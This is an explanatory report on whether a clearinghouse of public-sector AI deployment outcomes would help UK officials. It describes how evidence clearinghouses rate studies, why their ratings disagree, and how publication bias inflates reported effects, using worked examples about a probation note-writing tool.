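# Would a Shared Clearinghouse of AI Deployment Outcomes Improve Public Sector Decisions?

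## What an evidence clearinghouse is, and the case for one on government AI

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise meetings, draft letters, sort applications and help read medical scans. The officials who choose these systems often have little evidence of how well they work. Suppose a supplier offers a probation service a tool that turns the audio of officers' meetings with people under supervision into written notes. The supplier has a figure for hours saved. Other agencies have tried similar tools, and one or two may have dropped them, but the head of the service does not know which agencies, what they measured, or whether their officers spent the saved hours correcting the notes. The head can rely on the supplier's figure, ask a colleague elsewhere, or run a pilot that takes months and may repeat one that another agency has already finished.

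Medicine, education and social policy faced this difficulty earlier and developed evidence clearinghouses, which search for studies of interventions, rate them by published standards and post the results for decision makers. An intervention is anything an agency might do or buy, such as a reading scheme, a parenting course or a drug. *AI-Augmented Clearinghouse to Facilitate Evidence-Based Decision-Making and Social Spending* (Buckley, Fishbein and Wollman, 2025) reports that the United States and Europe had up to 24 clearinghouses by December 2024. In Britain, a research institute has proposed one for public sector AI, and a parliamentary committee has asked for something close to it. Whether such a clearinghouse would improve decisions depends a good deal on how clearinghouses work in practice.

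### The five steps

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company that began as a unit of the UK government, distinguishes primary evidence (individual studies) from secondary evidence (work that collects and weighs those studies). Clearinghouses produce secondary evidence, so they depend on studies that others have done. This limits them outside health and defence. The company estimates that research and development makes up less than 0.25% of government spending in fields such as education and social protection.

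Clearinghouse staff first search journals, databases and reports for evaluations of a programme. They discard studies whose design cannot separate the programme's effect from other influences. Two or more trained reviewers then rate each remaining study with a structured form, checking whether the groups were alike at the start, whether many people dropped out (and more from one group than the other), and whether the measures were reliable. Many clearinghouses use the answers to assign an evidence tier, such as strong, moderate or promising. Staff then describe the studies in a common format, write an overall account of what the programme does, and publish it on a free website where users can filter by outcome, population or setting. Some sites add the programme's cost and the training it needs. Buckley and colleagues describe the same work but count screening as part of the search and the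 common-format description as a separate step. People do most of this work by hand.

### What the studies measure

Screening and rating both depend on how a study was designed. Suppose the probation service has 200 officers and draws lots to give 100 of them the note-writing tool, while the other 100 carry on typing. After two months, the officers with the tool spend an average of 24 minutes on the notes of each meeting and the others spend 30. This is a randomised trial, a study that assigns people or sites by chance. Drawing lots spreads the quick typists, the enthusiasts and the officers with easy caseloads roughly equally between the two groups, so the six-minute gap comes either from the tool or from chance differences between the groups.

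The standard error measures that luck. If the service reran the trial many times with fresh draws, the results would vary around the true value, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. Suppose officers' times have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 12 minutes. With 100 officers on each side, the standard error of the difference is √(12²/100 + 12²/100), or about 1.7 minutes. A common rule of thumb is to take two standard errors either side of the result, which gives a plausible range of 2.6 to 9.4 minutes saved. With only ten officers on each side, the standard error rises to 5.4 minutes, and the range runs from almost five minutes lost to almost seventeen saved. Many pilots are closer to ten officers than to a hundred, and the head of the service can learn little from a result like that.

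The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation, or 6/12 = 0.5. Reviewers use effect sizes to put a study that counted minutes on the same scale as one that scored the quality of the notes. An effect size does not account for cost, so an effect of 0.5 may or may not justify the licence fee.

Agencies often cannot or will not assign a tool at random. A quasi-experiment still uses a comparison group, but without random assignment. For example, if a northern office adopts the tool and its time per meeting falls from 33 minutes to 24, while a southern office without the tool goes from 31 to 29, the tool's estimated saving is seven minutes (nine minus two). That estimate is right only if the northern office would also have improved by just two minutes without the tool. If its manager volunteered for the pilot because she was already overhauling the paperwork, the seven minutes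 include the effect of her work. An agency with no comparison group would report a saving of nine minutes. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* tells evaluators to look for a feasible experiment first, and to be open to quasi-experiments and other approaches beyond randomised trials.

### From medical reviews to What Works centres

Archie Cochrane, a Scottish epidemiologist, complained in 1979 that doctors had no organised summary of their own randomised trials. In 1993 researchers founded the Cochrane Collaboration, now called Cochrane, to write such summaries and keep them up to date. Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, which rates programmes meant to keep young people healthy and out of trouble, dates from 1996. Buckley, who works on Blueprints, and colleagues call it the longest-standing online clearinghouse. The British government set up NICE,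 now the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, in 1999 to judge which treatments the National Health Service should pay for. The health service in England must fund the drugs NICE recommends in its formal appraisals, a power few clearinghouses have.

The US Department of Education began its What Works Clearinghouse in 2002, just as a new federal law, the No Child Left Behind Act, pressed schools to use research. Sparks (2024), in *What Works Clearinghouse*, describes widespread early complaints that it was too slow to release findings schools could act on. It gained prominence in 2016, after another law let districts choose any improvement approach backed by evidence. It also inspired imitators before the department cancelled many of its research arm's contracts in February 2025. In 2013, Britain launched its What Works Network, which joined NICE with newer centres for fields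 such as education and crime.

David Halpern, the government's What Works adviser from 2013 to 2023, makes the economic argument for sharing evidence in his foreword to the Behavioural Insights Team's review. Teachers in Manchester, Melbourne, Montreal and Memphis are all working out how to help children learn maths, and it makes no sense for each place to find the answer alone. A good evaluation is expensive to produce but almost free to read, so agencies left to themselves will produce too few. The argument may be stronger for AI, since a handful of large technology companies dominate the market and many agencies are considering much the same products.

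### Registers, incident databases and outcomes

Governments already keep several kinds of records about AI, and people confuse them. An AI register, or inventory, lists the systems a government uses, with their purpose and owner. An incident database collects reports of harms or near misses. An outcomes clearinghouse would instead collect outcome records, each describing what a deployment changed, compared with what, for whom and at what cost. A deployment here means an AI system in use or on trial in a public body's real work.

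In the probation example, the head of the service could learn from a register that a neighbouring region has a similar tool and whom to contact about it. An incident database might include a report that the tool attributed one person's threat to somebody else in the room. Neither would show whether the tool saved officers six minutes a meeting or no time at all, because neither compares work done with the tool to work done without it.

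A clearinghouse would still need a good register, because only a full list of deployments can show how many have no reported results. Britain does not have that list. mySociety's *What do we need to better understand government use of AI?* (2026) points out that some relevant systems are missing from the public hub of the country's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and argues that even the best central register is unlikely to capture every use. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI in the public sector*, nobody in government has a systematic view of which AI tools departments are deploying or which ones work.

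### The proposal

The proposal comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI in society. Imogen Parker, an associate director, spent the spring of 2025 distilling six years of the institute's research on public services. In *Do we need a 'What Works Centre' for public sector AI?*, Parker (2025) concluded that government should add a centre for AI to the existing What Works centres. The centre would start from a public problem and ask whether AI solves it better than the alternatives. Parker's examples are whether a given tool could speed up or improve benefits assessments, and whether spending on AI would cut fraud more than traditional methods do. The centre would consider value for money and the effects on professional work as well as time saved. It would employ technical specialists whom other What Works centres may lack, and it could host a repository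 of use cases so that departments stop repeating one another's work. Parker adds that it might reassure a public worried about the influence of private companies, depending on how independent it was.

Parker does not estimate what a centre would cost. She models it on NICE, which is an optimistic comparison, because NICE has hundreds of thousands of studies to draw on and Parker herself complains that systematic evaluation of public sector AI tools does not yet exist. A centre for AI would spend its early years getting studies done before it had much to rate. Her complaint still held in May 2026, when the institute published a briefing on what it called recurring weaknesses in the evidence. Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that the institute warned that claims about AI savings were already shaping government policy and spending.

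Parker could also cite Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines how well government spends money. Its March 2025 report, *Use of AI in Government*, found "no systematic mechanism for bringing together and disseminating the learning" from pilots across government, and few examples of successful adoption at scale. The committee told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to set up a mechanism for gathering and spreading intelligence on pilots and their evaluation. This is less than a clearinghouse, because the committee did not ask anyone to rate the evidence.

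### What the government has done

The government agreed. Its reply in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025) that June set a target of May 2026. The government planned to meet it through the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a portfolio of pilots in areas such as health, education and planning. The department would evaluate the pilots rigorously and turn the lessons into guides and case studies. In August, Government Digital Service's *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2025) went further and promised to capture insights from every Exemplar, "whether they succeed or not".

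By December 2025, the first guides and case studies were on the AI Knowledge Hub, a public website of examples, guidance and reusable prompts, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025). That month a parliamentarian asked ministers which departmental pilots had succeeded and which had failed. The minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), pointed to the Exemplars and the Hub but listed no results. In February 2026 the Treasury appointed a panel of outside advisers, including IBM and the Tony Blair Institute. *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (Dunton, 2026) reports that one of the panel's jobs was to test whether departments were sharing lessons from pilots effectively, so the Treasury was evidently unsure that they were.

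The Hub is the closest thing Britain has to the committee's mechanism. *Public sector and AI*, Whittaker's legal note on the launch, records that the Hub's makers wanted "stories of success and caution". But the library of use cases was for applications that had "delivered measurable outcomes", a test that a failed pilot would have difficulty meeting. The AI Knowledge Hub now asks that new content meet a user need, avoid duplication, come as a practical summary, and inform, empower or inspire the use of AI. Its criteria do not mention a comparison group or a measured result. The site is stricter about prompts, and requires anyone who submits one to state how far colleagues or analysts have verified it. Of the five steps, the Hub does some searching and a fair amount of publishing, but no rating.

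That became a practical matter in the spring of 2026, when the department closed four of its pilots: Redbox, which helped civil servants summarise policy and prepare briefings; Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; Caddy, a chatbot for Citizens Advice advisers; and Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), the minister, Ian Murray, wrote that the pilots had shown AI could improve workplace efficiency, that newer and widely available products had overtaken several of them, and that the department would share its findings through the Hub. An agency thinking of buying one of those newer products would want to know how large the efficiency gains were and what they were measured against, but the Hub's criteria don't require anyone to publish this.

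The May 2026 deadline has passed. The department's top official wrote to the committee that month about six of its recommendations, most of them running late. The one on pilots was not among the six, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). That could mean the department regards it as done. A few weeks later, *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), by the department's own Government Digital Service, acknowledged that teams struggled to show value early on and that departments were repeatedly doing similar work in parallel, which is close to what the committee had complained of fifteen months before. The achievements it lists are mostly counts of use, such as the more than 150,000 meetings that AI tools have summarised in probation, and that count would not help the head of the probation service decide whether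 to buy one. Departments were also due to start sharing annual performance data with each other from August 2026, according to Trendall's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (2026), but those figures describe whole services and would not isolate what an AI tool contributed.

### How a clearinghouse could fail

A proper clearinghouse would do the rating that the Hub leaves out, but the experience of older clearinghouses suggests it could still disappoint. The ratings might be poor. Sparks notes that education clearinghouses have no consistent standard for calling a programme evidence-based, and a grade that depends on which site awarded it is not much use to a buyer. Results might be missing, since neither suppliers nor departments gain much by writing up failed pilots. Officials might also fail to find the evidence, consult it or change a decision because of it. Sparks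 found that teachers and school leaders still struggled to find programmes with evidence behind them two decades after the US What Works Clearinghouse opened.

The last worry is transferability, or how well a result from one place, time or model version holds in another. A tool that saved six minutes a meeting in one probation service may save none in another with harder cases or a later version of the software. The four pilots that the British government closed had been public for little more than a year, and the minister said several were already out of date.

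## How clearinghouses rate evidence and why their ratings disagree

The grade that a clearinghouse gives a programme depends on dozens of smaller judgements about particular studies. The US education department's What Works Clearinghouse (2022) sets out its rules for those judgements in a handbook of more than 200 pages, currently in version 5.0. The example below applies the handbook's real thresholds to an invented study to show how the rules work.

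### One study, step by step

A researcher tests an after-school reading scheme with 400 pupils in eight schools. She draws lots within each school, so that 200 pupils get a tutor and 200 do not. All 400 are due to sit the state reading test at the end of the year.

Reviewers first check whether a study is eligible. The report must be public, in English, no more than 20 years old, and about pupils or staff in the United States or another wealthy English-speaking country. A randomised trial has an eligible design, but a study that only compares the same pupils' scores in autumn and spring does not.

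Reviewers then check that the test measures what it appears to measure, gives consistent scores and works the same way for both groups. They accept a state test without further evidence, but for most other measures they want figures, such as at least 0.60 for internal consistency (how well the items on a test agree with one another). They would reject a test built on the passages the tutors had taught from, since it would give the tutored pupils an advantage. A study that used a test written by the tutoring company could still pass, but in subjects with plenty of independent tests the clearinghouse won't base its rating on the company's own test.

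Reviewers also look for a confounding factor, something that is true of everyone in one group and no one in the other. If all the tutored pupils had come from one school and all the others from a second, reviewers couldn't separate the effect of the tutors from that of the school, and the study would immediately get the lowest rating. Here every school has pupils in both groups.

The harder part is attrition, the loss of participants. Of the 200 tutored pupils, 170 sit the final test, and of the other 200, 184 do. The groups have lost 15% and 8%, so overall attrition is 11.5% and the gap between them is seven percentage points. The gap is the greater worry, because if struggling readers quit the tutoring and skipped the test, the tutored group would look better than it should. For each level of overall attrition, the clearinghouse sets two limits on the gap, one cautious and one optimistic,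 to keep the likely bias below 0.05 standard deviations. At about 12% overall, the limits are 6.2 and 10.9 points. Reviewers use the cautious limit where the programme itself could affect who stays, and the handbook gives programmes outside school hours as an example, so a seven-point gap is too large here.

The trial therefore loses the benefit of random assignment. The researcher now has to show that the remaining groups of 170 and 184 pupils were alike at the start, much as she would in a quasi-experiment. A starting gap of up to 0.05 standard deviations is acceptable, one between 0.05 and 0.25 requires a statistical correction, and a larger one means the study fails to meet the standards. If the remaining tutored pupils began the year 0.12 standard deviations ahead and she corrects for it, the study is rated "Meets WWC Standards With Reservations", the middle of three ratings and the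 highest a quasi-experiment can get. A randomised trial with low attrition can get the top rating.

### From a study to a programme

The rating so far reflects how far to trust the result, but the grade that schools see also depends on the result itself. Suppose the tutored pupils finish 0.20 standard deviations ahead, with a standard error of 0.08. The gain is 2.5 standard errors above zero, so the clearinghouse treats it as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gain this large. The clearinghouse then assigns an evidence tier.

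The tiers come from the Every Student Succeeds Act, the 2015 law on federal support for schools. The Act requires at least one well-run randomised trial for strong evidence, one quasi-experiment for moderate evidence, and one study that corrects statistically for differences between groups for promising evidence. The fourth tier covers programmes that have only a good rationale, as long as someone is still studying them. The clearinghouse applies the top three tiers more strictly. A single study counts as strong or moderate evidence only if it covers more than one site and at least 350 people, and promising evidence must also come from a study that meets the clearinghouse's standards.

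Our trial covers eight schools and 354 pupils and has the middle rating, so its evidence counts as moderate. If five more pupils had missed the test, the evidence would have counted as only promising. If the tutors had worked during lessons, the reviewers could have chosen the optimistic attrition limit, which would have made the evidence strong. Either change could have happened without the tutoring being any better or worse.

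When a programme has several studies, the clearinghouse averages their effects within each outcome area, such as reading comprehension, and weights each study by one over its standard error squared. If a second trial with 120 pupils finds a gain of only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.16, the first trial gets four times the weight and the average is 0.17. That is still more than two standard errors above zero, so with those weights the grade stays at moderate. The clearinghouse also tries to give the best-designed studies most of the weight when their samples are large enough. The headline grade can still overstate the evidence, because the clearinghouse lists a programme under the best grade it earned in any outcome area.

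Often a rating has only one study behind it, so there are no results to average. *What Does 'Evidence-Based' Mean?* (Sparks, 2024) reports a finding by Jean Stockard, an emerita professor at the University of Oregon, that half of the clearinghouse's intervention reports rested on a single study. Suppose that one programme in ten works, that a trial detects a real effect 80% of the time, and that 2.5% of trials of useless programmes show a significant gain by luck. Out of 100 programmes with one trial each, eight good ones and about two useless ones would pass, so roughly a fifth of the passes would be mistakes. If the clearinghouse required two successful trials, fewer than one pass in a hundred would be a mistake. However, three or four of the ten good programmes would fail, and somebody would have to pay for the second round of trials.

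### Different ladders

Clearinghouses make that trade-off differently. The US health department's Prevention Services Clearinghouse rates services meant to keep children out of foster care, and federal law ties funding to its ratings. *Clearinghouse Standards of Evidence on the Transparency, Openness, and Reproducibility* (Mayo-Wilson, Grant and Supplee, 2021) describes its four grades: well-supported, supported, promising, and does not currently meet criteria. The top two depend on whether the benefit lasts after the service ends, which the education tiers do not consider.

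| | What Works Clearinghouse, for schools | Prevention Services Clearinghouse, for families |
|---|---|---|
| Top grade | Strong: significant gain, mostly from studies with the best rating, at more than one site, with 350 or more people | Well-supported: gains in two separate studies, at least one lasting 12 months after the service ends |
| Middle grade | Moderate: as above, but mostly from studies with the middle rating | Supported: a gain in one study, lasting at least six months after the service ends |
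| Lowest pass | Promising: significant gain, but at one site or with too few people | Promising: a gain in one study, with no need for it to last |

On the right-hand scale, our tutoring trial would be rated "promising" because it is a single study that measured reading only at the end of the year. On the left-hand scale, it would be rated "moderate", and a "promising" rating would mean the trial was too small. Child welfare has another scale. Washington University in St. Louis lists the five grades used by California's clearinghouse, which run from "well-supported" to "concerning practice".

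Bergum, Grigg and colleagues (2019), in *How to Be an Informed Consumer of Evidence Ratings*, compared six clearinghouses in and around public health, including their own, and also found that some required a more thorough search for evidence and more robust results than others for their best rating. Some listed only programmes that work, while others also listed those with no effect, mixed evidence or no qualifying studies, so a listing alone does not show that a programme works.

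### How often they disagree

Wadhwa, Zheng and Cook (2024), in *How Consistent Are Meanings of “Evidence-Based”?*, read the standards of 12 education clearinghouses and compared the ratings that 10 of them gave to 1,359 programmes. Of these programmes, 83% had been rated by only one clearinghouse. The clearinghouses gave similar ratings to only about 30% of the remaining 230 or so, which is roughly 70 programmes.

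According to Sparks, in more than 80% of the cases where two ratings matched, both clearinghouses had judged the programme ineffective. That would leave roughly a dozen programmes, out of 1,359, that two clearinghouses agreed were effective. The agreement on ineffective programmes may also be less informative than it seems, because a programme with no decent study will fail almost any standard. A failing grade does not always distinguish programmes that researchers have shown not to work from those that nobody has tested properly.

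Five clearinghouses have reviewed Peer-Assisted Learning Strategies, a peer-tutoring programme for reading and maths, and their ratings differ. One recommended the whole programme and another called it promising. Two judged the subjects separately; one of them recommended the maths version, while the other found neither version promising. The fifth judged the programme outcome by outcome and recommended it for some purposes but not others. A head teacher looking for a reading programme could find it recommended, rated promising or rated not promising, depending on which site she opened.

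Some of that spread comes from clearinghouses answering slightly different questions, but Wadhwa and colleagues traced most of the inconsistency in their sample to disagreement about whether a high rating requires that the result has been repeated, that the effect has lasted, or both. All 12 clearinghouses value random assignment. The same three researchers, with Zheng as lead author, had found much the same in 2022 when they compared 13 clearinghouses for social and behavioural programmes. Of the 2,525 programmes, 82% had been rated by only one clearinghouse, and the main sources of conflict were again replication and lasting effects. Agreement was higher, at about 55% of the programmes that exactly two clearinghouses had rated, so the 30% for education should not be assumed to hold in other fields. Programmes that attract several reviews are also probably not typical of the rest.

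### Does "evidence-based" mean anything?

Critics think these figures leave the term "evidence-based" meaningless. Wadhwa and colleagues call the identification of evidence-based programmes "more of a policy aspiration than a reliable research practice". The teacher-critic who blogs as Curmudgucation (2024) argues more bluntly that the federal definition stretches to "something you kind of think probably could work". Researchers in special education have complained that people misapply the term so often that it adds to the confusion about what works. *Thinking and Communicating Clearly About Evidence-based Practices in Special Education* (2021) repeats that complaint but recommends keeping the term and teaching an accurate definition.

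The critics are largely right about the phrase itself. A label that applies both to programmes with two successful trials and to programmes with only a plausible rationale can't guide a purchase. It also invites abuse. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues note that programme developers use clearinghouse ratings in their marketing. A developer with five ratings can therefore advertise the most favourable one.

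Clearinghouses disagree mostly because they apply different published thresholds to the evidence. Users can correct for this, which they could not do if reviewers were reading the same trial differently. *Discrepancies in Ratings of Behavioral Healthcare Interventions*, a separate study of websites that rate behavioural health programmes, also found that the rating criteria caused most of the disagreement, while the choice of studies did not seem to matter. A user who knows this can check directly whether anyone has repeated a result and how long the effect lasted. Clearinghouses also share some rules. For example, the HHS Office of Population Affairs (2023), which reviews programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy, judges attrition by the education clearinghouse's limits.

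Defenders argue that clearinghouses differ because they serve different purposes, which explains some of the disagreement but not all of it. The founder of the Successful Practices Network, one of the bodies in the 2024 study, told Sparks that it does not try to align its definition with anyone else's, partly because skills such as critical thinking are hard to capture in a written test. Similarly, an agency that wants to keep children out of foster care has good reason to insist on effects that last. But ratings have also differed within a single clearinghouse. Before version 5.0, the What Works Clearinghouse let the teams for different topics adjust some of its standards, and the same study sometimes received different ratings. It stopped the practice because of the inconsistency and confusion. Differences in purpose also don't explain why a head teacher choosing a reading scheme should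 get different answers from different sites, since her purpose is the same whichever one she uses.

The other defence is that explicit standards, even conflicting ones, are better than none. This seems likely to me, but there is little direct evidence for it.

The National Academies' *Blueprint for a National Prevention Infrastructure for Mental, Emotional, and Behavioral Disorders* (2025) still lists the effectiveness of clearinghouses among the subjects that need research. The case for standards rests mostly on what happens without them. Buckley and colleagues argue that when reviews stall, buyers fall back on marketing claims or out-of-date summaries. US job-training law, for example, has no definition of "evidence-based". America Forward's *Setting the Right Standard* (2026) urges Congress to adopt one, after a bill that would have borrowed the definition used for schools narrowly failed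 to pass. Published standards also made the critics' research possible, since Wadhwa and her colleagues could trace the disagreements only because each clearinghouse had written down its rules.

Penn State's *Results First Clearinghouse Database* offers a partial remedy by gathering the ratings of nine national clearinghouses in one place. The database's founders, the Pew Charitable Trusts, used coloured dots to translate the different scales into a common one (University at Albany, 2019). Users can see when two clearinghouses disagree, but they still have to work out which one addressed the question they care about.

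### What strict standards throw away

Most clearinghouses use a hierarchy of evidence that ranks randomised trials highest, quasi-experiments below them, and most other studies lower still or not at all. Stockard objects that this wastes information. She analysed more than 120 studies of Reading Mastery, a widely used literacy programme, and found that reviews gave more consistent and precise results when they went beyond randomised trials. But adding studies narrows the plausible range even when they are all biased in the same direction. If schools that volunteer for a programme tend to improve anyway, a hundred comparisons of volunteers with non-volunteers will together produce a precise estimate that is too high.

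The objection is stronger when a clearinghouse excludes a design only because it has no rules for reviewing it. The What Works Clearinghouse does not review interrupted time series without a comparison group, which measure one group many times before and after a change. Its handbook says that such studies may produce credible estimates, but that they are excluded because the clearinghouse has no standards for reviewing them.

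Cost is another reason to relax evidence standards. Julie Brosnan of the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford group that studies tutoring, told Sparks that running a randomised trial of every tutoring programme would be neither feasible nor cost-effective when the evidence for tutoring in general is so strong. She would have schools check that a programme shares the features of those that worked, and then monitor it. That seems sensible for a crowded market of similar products, and may eventually suit AI note-writing tools, but only after the first good trials. In the meantime, a clearinghouse can publish weak studies and grade them as weak, which is more informative for buyers than publishing nothing.

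### What a rating scheme for AI would have to add

Strict rules would exclude or downgrade much of the evidence available to a clearinghouse for government AI. For example, if a trial of the probation service's note-writing tool randomly assigned 200 officers and found that the tool saved six minutes per meeting, the study could earn the top rating under the education rules. The tool itself would be rated only "promising", because the trial had one site and fewer than 350 people. The comparison of a northern office with a southern one would fail because each group had only one office, and a before-and-after pilot would be ineligible. If Parker is right that systematic evaluation of public sector AI barely exists, most current pilots would do no better.

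The handbook does include one design that suits software, the single-case study, in which researchers measure the same person or group repeatedly with the programme on and off. To earn the top rating, such a study usually needs at least six measurements before the programme first starts. An agency can switch a note-writing tool off for a fortnight and then on again, whereas a school cannot undo a year of reading lessons.

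Other parts of the scheme would need additions, starting with the baseline. A tool that saves officers six minutes compared with typing by hand might save only one minute compared with the dictation software already on their computers. The US education department's research institute encourages researchers to document what the comparison group received and what the programme cost, but it keeps these principles separate from its clearinghouse's ratings. An AI tool's grade should be reported with the alternative it outperformed.

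Average results can also hide poor results for particular groups. The education clearinghouse bases a study's grade on the full sample and treats group results as supplementary. If a transcription tool gets 3% of words wrong for nine people in ten and 13% wrong for the tenth, its average error rate is 4%. That looks respectable, but the higher error rate could harm the tenth person if the notes go to a court. An AI scheme would need error rates by group, and a rule that a bad enough result for one group caps the grade. What Works for Health, the clearinghouse that Bergum and colleagues run, is a partial precedent because it assesses a programme's likely effect on different socioeconomic, racial and geographic groups.

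Since version 5.0, the education clearinghouse has accepted studies of bundled programmes, on the ground that a trial can give a valid estimate for the whole package. With an AI tool, the package includes the people who check its output. If officers in the trial compared every note with the recording, and officers elsewhere only skim the notes, the second group is using a different intervention and the grade does not cover it. An outcome record would therefore have to state who checked the output, how long the checks took and how often they led to corrections.

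A clearinghouse should also show cost next to the grade. The Community Guide, a US public health service, already analyzes the economics of the strategies it recommends. An officer who saves six minutes on each of 20 weekly meetings gets back two hours a week, provided the six minutes already account for time spent checking.

The education clearinghouse accepts studies up to 20 years old, which is defensible for a method of teaching phonics, but a supplier can replace the model inside an AI product overnight and keep the product's name. A grade for an AI product would have to state which version researchers tested and when. If the supplier changed the model, the grade would have to become provisional until somebody repeated at least part of the test.

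## Missing and inflated results

A clearinghouse can rate only the studies it finds. When favourable results are more likely to be published than unfavourable ones, the published record is too optimistic. This is known as publication bias, and reviewers can pass it on to readers even if they apply every rating rule correctly.

### How unfavourable results disappear

Most null results, which show no clear effect, go missing before anyone writes a paper. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, followed 221 survey experiments from one American programme, which vetted researchers' proposals and ran the experiments on representative samples of adults. The programme had a list of every experiment, so they could check what became of each. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. EASE (2014), an association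 of science editors, summarises the publication rates as about 60% and 20%. Malhotra told the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science that the gap in writing up results was wider, with researchers 60 points less likely to write up null results than strong ones. A clearinghouse that searched journals more thoroughly would therefore not recover most of these studies.

Results can also change between the trial and the article. Outsiders can see this with medicines, because companies must register in advance every trial they intend to use to seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) used the agency's files to trace 105 antidepressant trials. The FDA had judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of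 the positive trials were published, compared with 25 of the others. Journal articles presented ten of those 25 as positive by leaving out an unfavourable outcome or replacing the main measure with a secondary one that had come out better.

That left 15 articles reporting a negative result. Five had abstracts concluding that the drug worked anyway, five more softened the failure, and one had no abstract but found a "trend for efficacy" in its discussion. Only four of the 77 published trials plainly reported that the drug had not beaten a placebo. In the journals, 62 of the 77 trials, or 81%, appeared to be successes, when the true share was about half. Other researchers also cited the positive trials almost three times as often, so anyone following references would have found even fewer of the failures.

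Publicly funded academics also leave results unpublished, though their motive is less obvious than a drug company's. In *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*, Driessen, Hollon and colleagues (2015) looked up 55 trials of talking therapies for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found no publication for 13. They asked the investigators for the missing data, and adding it cut the average effect from 0.52 standard deviations to 0.39. The therapies still seemed to help, but the new figure is rough because it includes only six unpublished comparisons.

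Trial size also affects which results get published. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) cites an earlier finding that 97% of heart trials costing more than $500,000 a year were published. A sponsor will notice if a trial that expensive produces no report. Small trials are easy to abandon, so they tend to be published only when their results look good.

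### The arithmetic

Suppose that the note-writing tool really saves two minutes a meeting, and that many probation services each test it with 72 officers on either side. If officers' times vary as much as in the earlier example, the standard error is two minutes. A saving counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, or 3.92 minutes. Now suppose that only the significant savings appear. Their average is

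average published estimate = true effect + standard error × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

where a is the threshold minus the true effect, divided by the standard error. The symbol φ(a) stands for the height of the standard bell curve at the point a, and Φ(a) for the share of the curve to the left of it. So 1 − Φ(a) is the share of trials that clear the threshold, and the fraction is their average distance above the true effect, counted in standard errors.

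Here a is (3.92 − 2)/2, or 0.96. The curve's height at that point is 0.252, and 16.9% of the area under the curve lies to the right. The fraction is 0.252/0.169, or 1.49, so the average published saving is 2 + 2 × 1.49, or about 5.0 minutes. Only 17% of the trials are published, and their average saving is two and a half times the real one. Even so, every published trial could have been flawless, with random assignment and no attrition, and earned the top rating.

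The damage depends heavily on the size of the trials.

| Officers on each side | Standard error (minutes) | Share of trials published | Average published saving (true saving: 2 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 6% | 12.8 |
| 72 | 2.0 | 17% | 5.0 |
| 1,152 | 0.5 | 98% | 2.0 |

Trials with more than a thousand officers in each group almost always detect the saving, so few of their results go unpublished for lack of significance. With ten officers in each group, a result reaches significance only if chance greatly exaggerates the saving, and the published results overstate it by a factor of six.

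The bias also makes good and bad products look alike. If the tool saved no time, 2.5% of the 72-officer trials would still clear the threshold by luck, and they would show an average saving of 4.7 minutes. A buyer could hardly tell that from the 5.0-minute average for the tool that works. In practice, some trials that miss the threshold also appear. If one in ten of them did, the average for the working tool would fall to 3.8 minutes, still nearly double the true saving.

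Requiring two successful trials is a weaker safeguard when suppliers can withhold failures. The previous section's estimate that fewer than one pass in a hundred would be a mistake was based on each programme having exactly two trials and the clearinghouse seeing both. A supplier that ran 20 trials of a useless product and released only the successes would have about a 9% chance of getting at least two.

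The unpublished trials are useful even when each one looks like a failure. Of twelve 72-officer trials, about two would clear the threshold and the other ten would seem inconclusive. Pooling all twelve trials cuts the standard error from 2 minutes to 0.58, so the plausible range for the saving is about 0.8 to 3.2 minutes. An agency with all twelve would know that the tool saves a little time.

### Two units that kept every result

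Publication bias usually can't be measured directly, because the unpublished studies are unavailable. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, found an exception among government teams that test nudges. A nudge is a small change in how officials present a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, with no new rule or significant financial incentive. Two of the largest such teams in the United States, the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American arm of the Behavioural Insights Team, had recorded every trial since 2015, whatever the result. By July 2019 they had recorded 165 trials, each with its own report, and 87% of the trials had never appeared in a working paper or journal.

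DellaVigna and Linos kept the randomised trials that had a clear control group, offered no money and measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated. They also dropped one trial that changed the default option. That left 126 trials, covering 23 million people. For comparison, they took published nudge trials from two earlier reviews and applied the same rules, which left 26 trials covering about 505,000 people.

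In trials published in journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the two government units' trials. Both gains are statistically significant, but an official who budgeted on the published figure would expect about six times the benefit that the units were getting.

The typical nudge in the journals went to 484 people and the typical government one to about 10,000. The journal trials could therefore reliably detect only effects of about six percentage points or more, while the government trials could detect effects of less than one point. In their 2020 draft, DellaVigna and Linos counted nine journal papers whose best result fell just above the threshold for statistical significance and two whose best result fell just below it, a suspicious gap. The less sensitive journal trials also reported larger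 effects, but the government trials showed no clear pattern of that kind.

The two economists estimated how much of the gap came from selection by fitting a statistical model in which journals publish every significant result and only some of the others. The best fit implied that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be published. Correcting for this lowered the average effect in journals from 8.7 points to 3.9. In the published analysis, selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in the kinds of nudge tested. More than a quarter of the journal nudges involved meeting people in person, which had large effects, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

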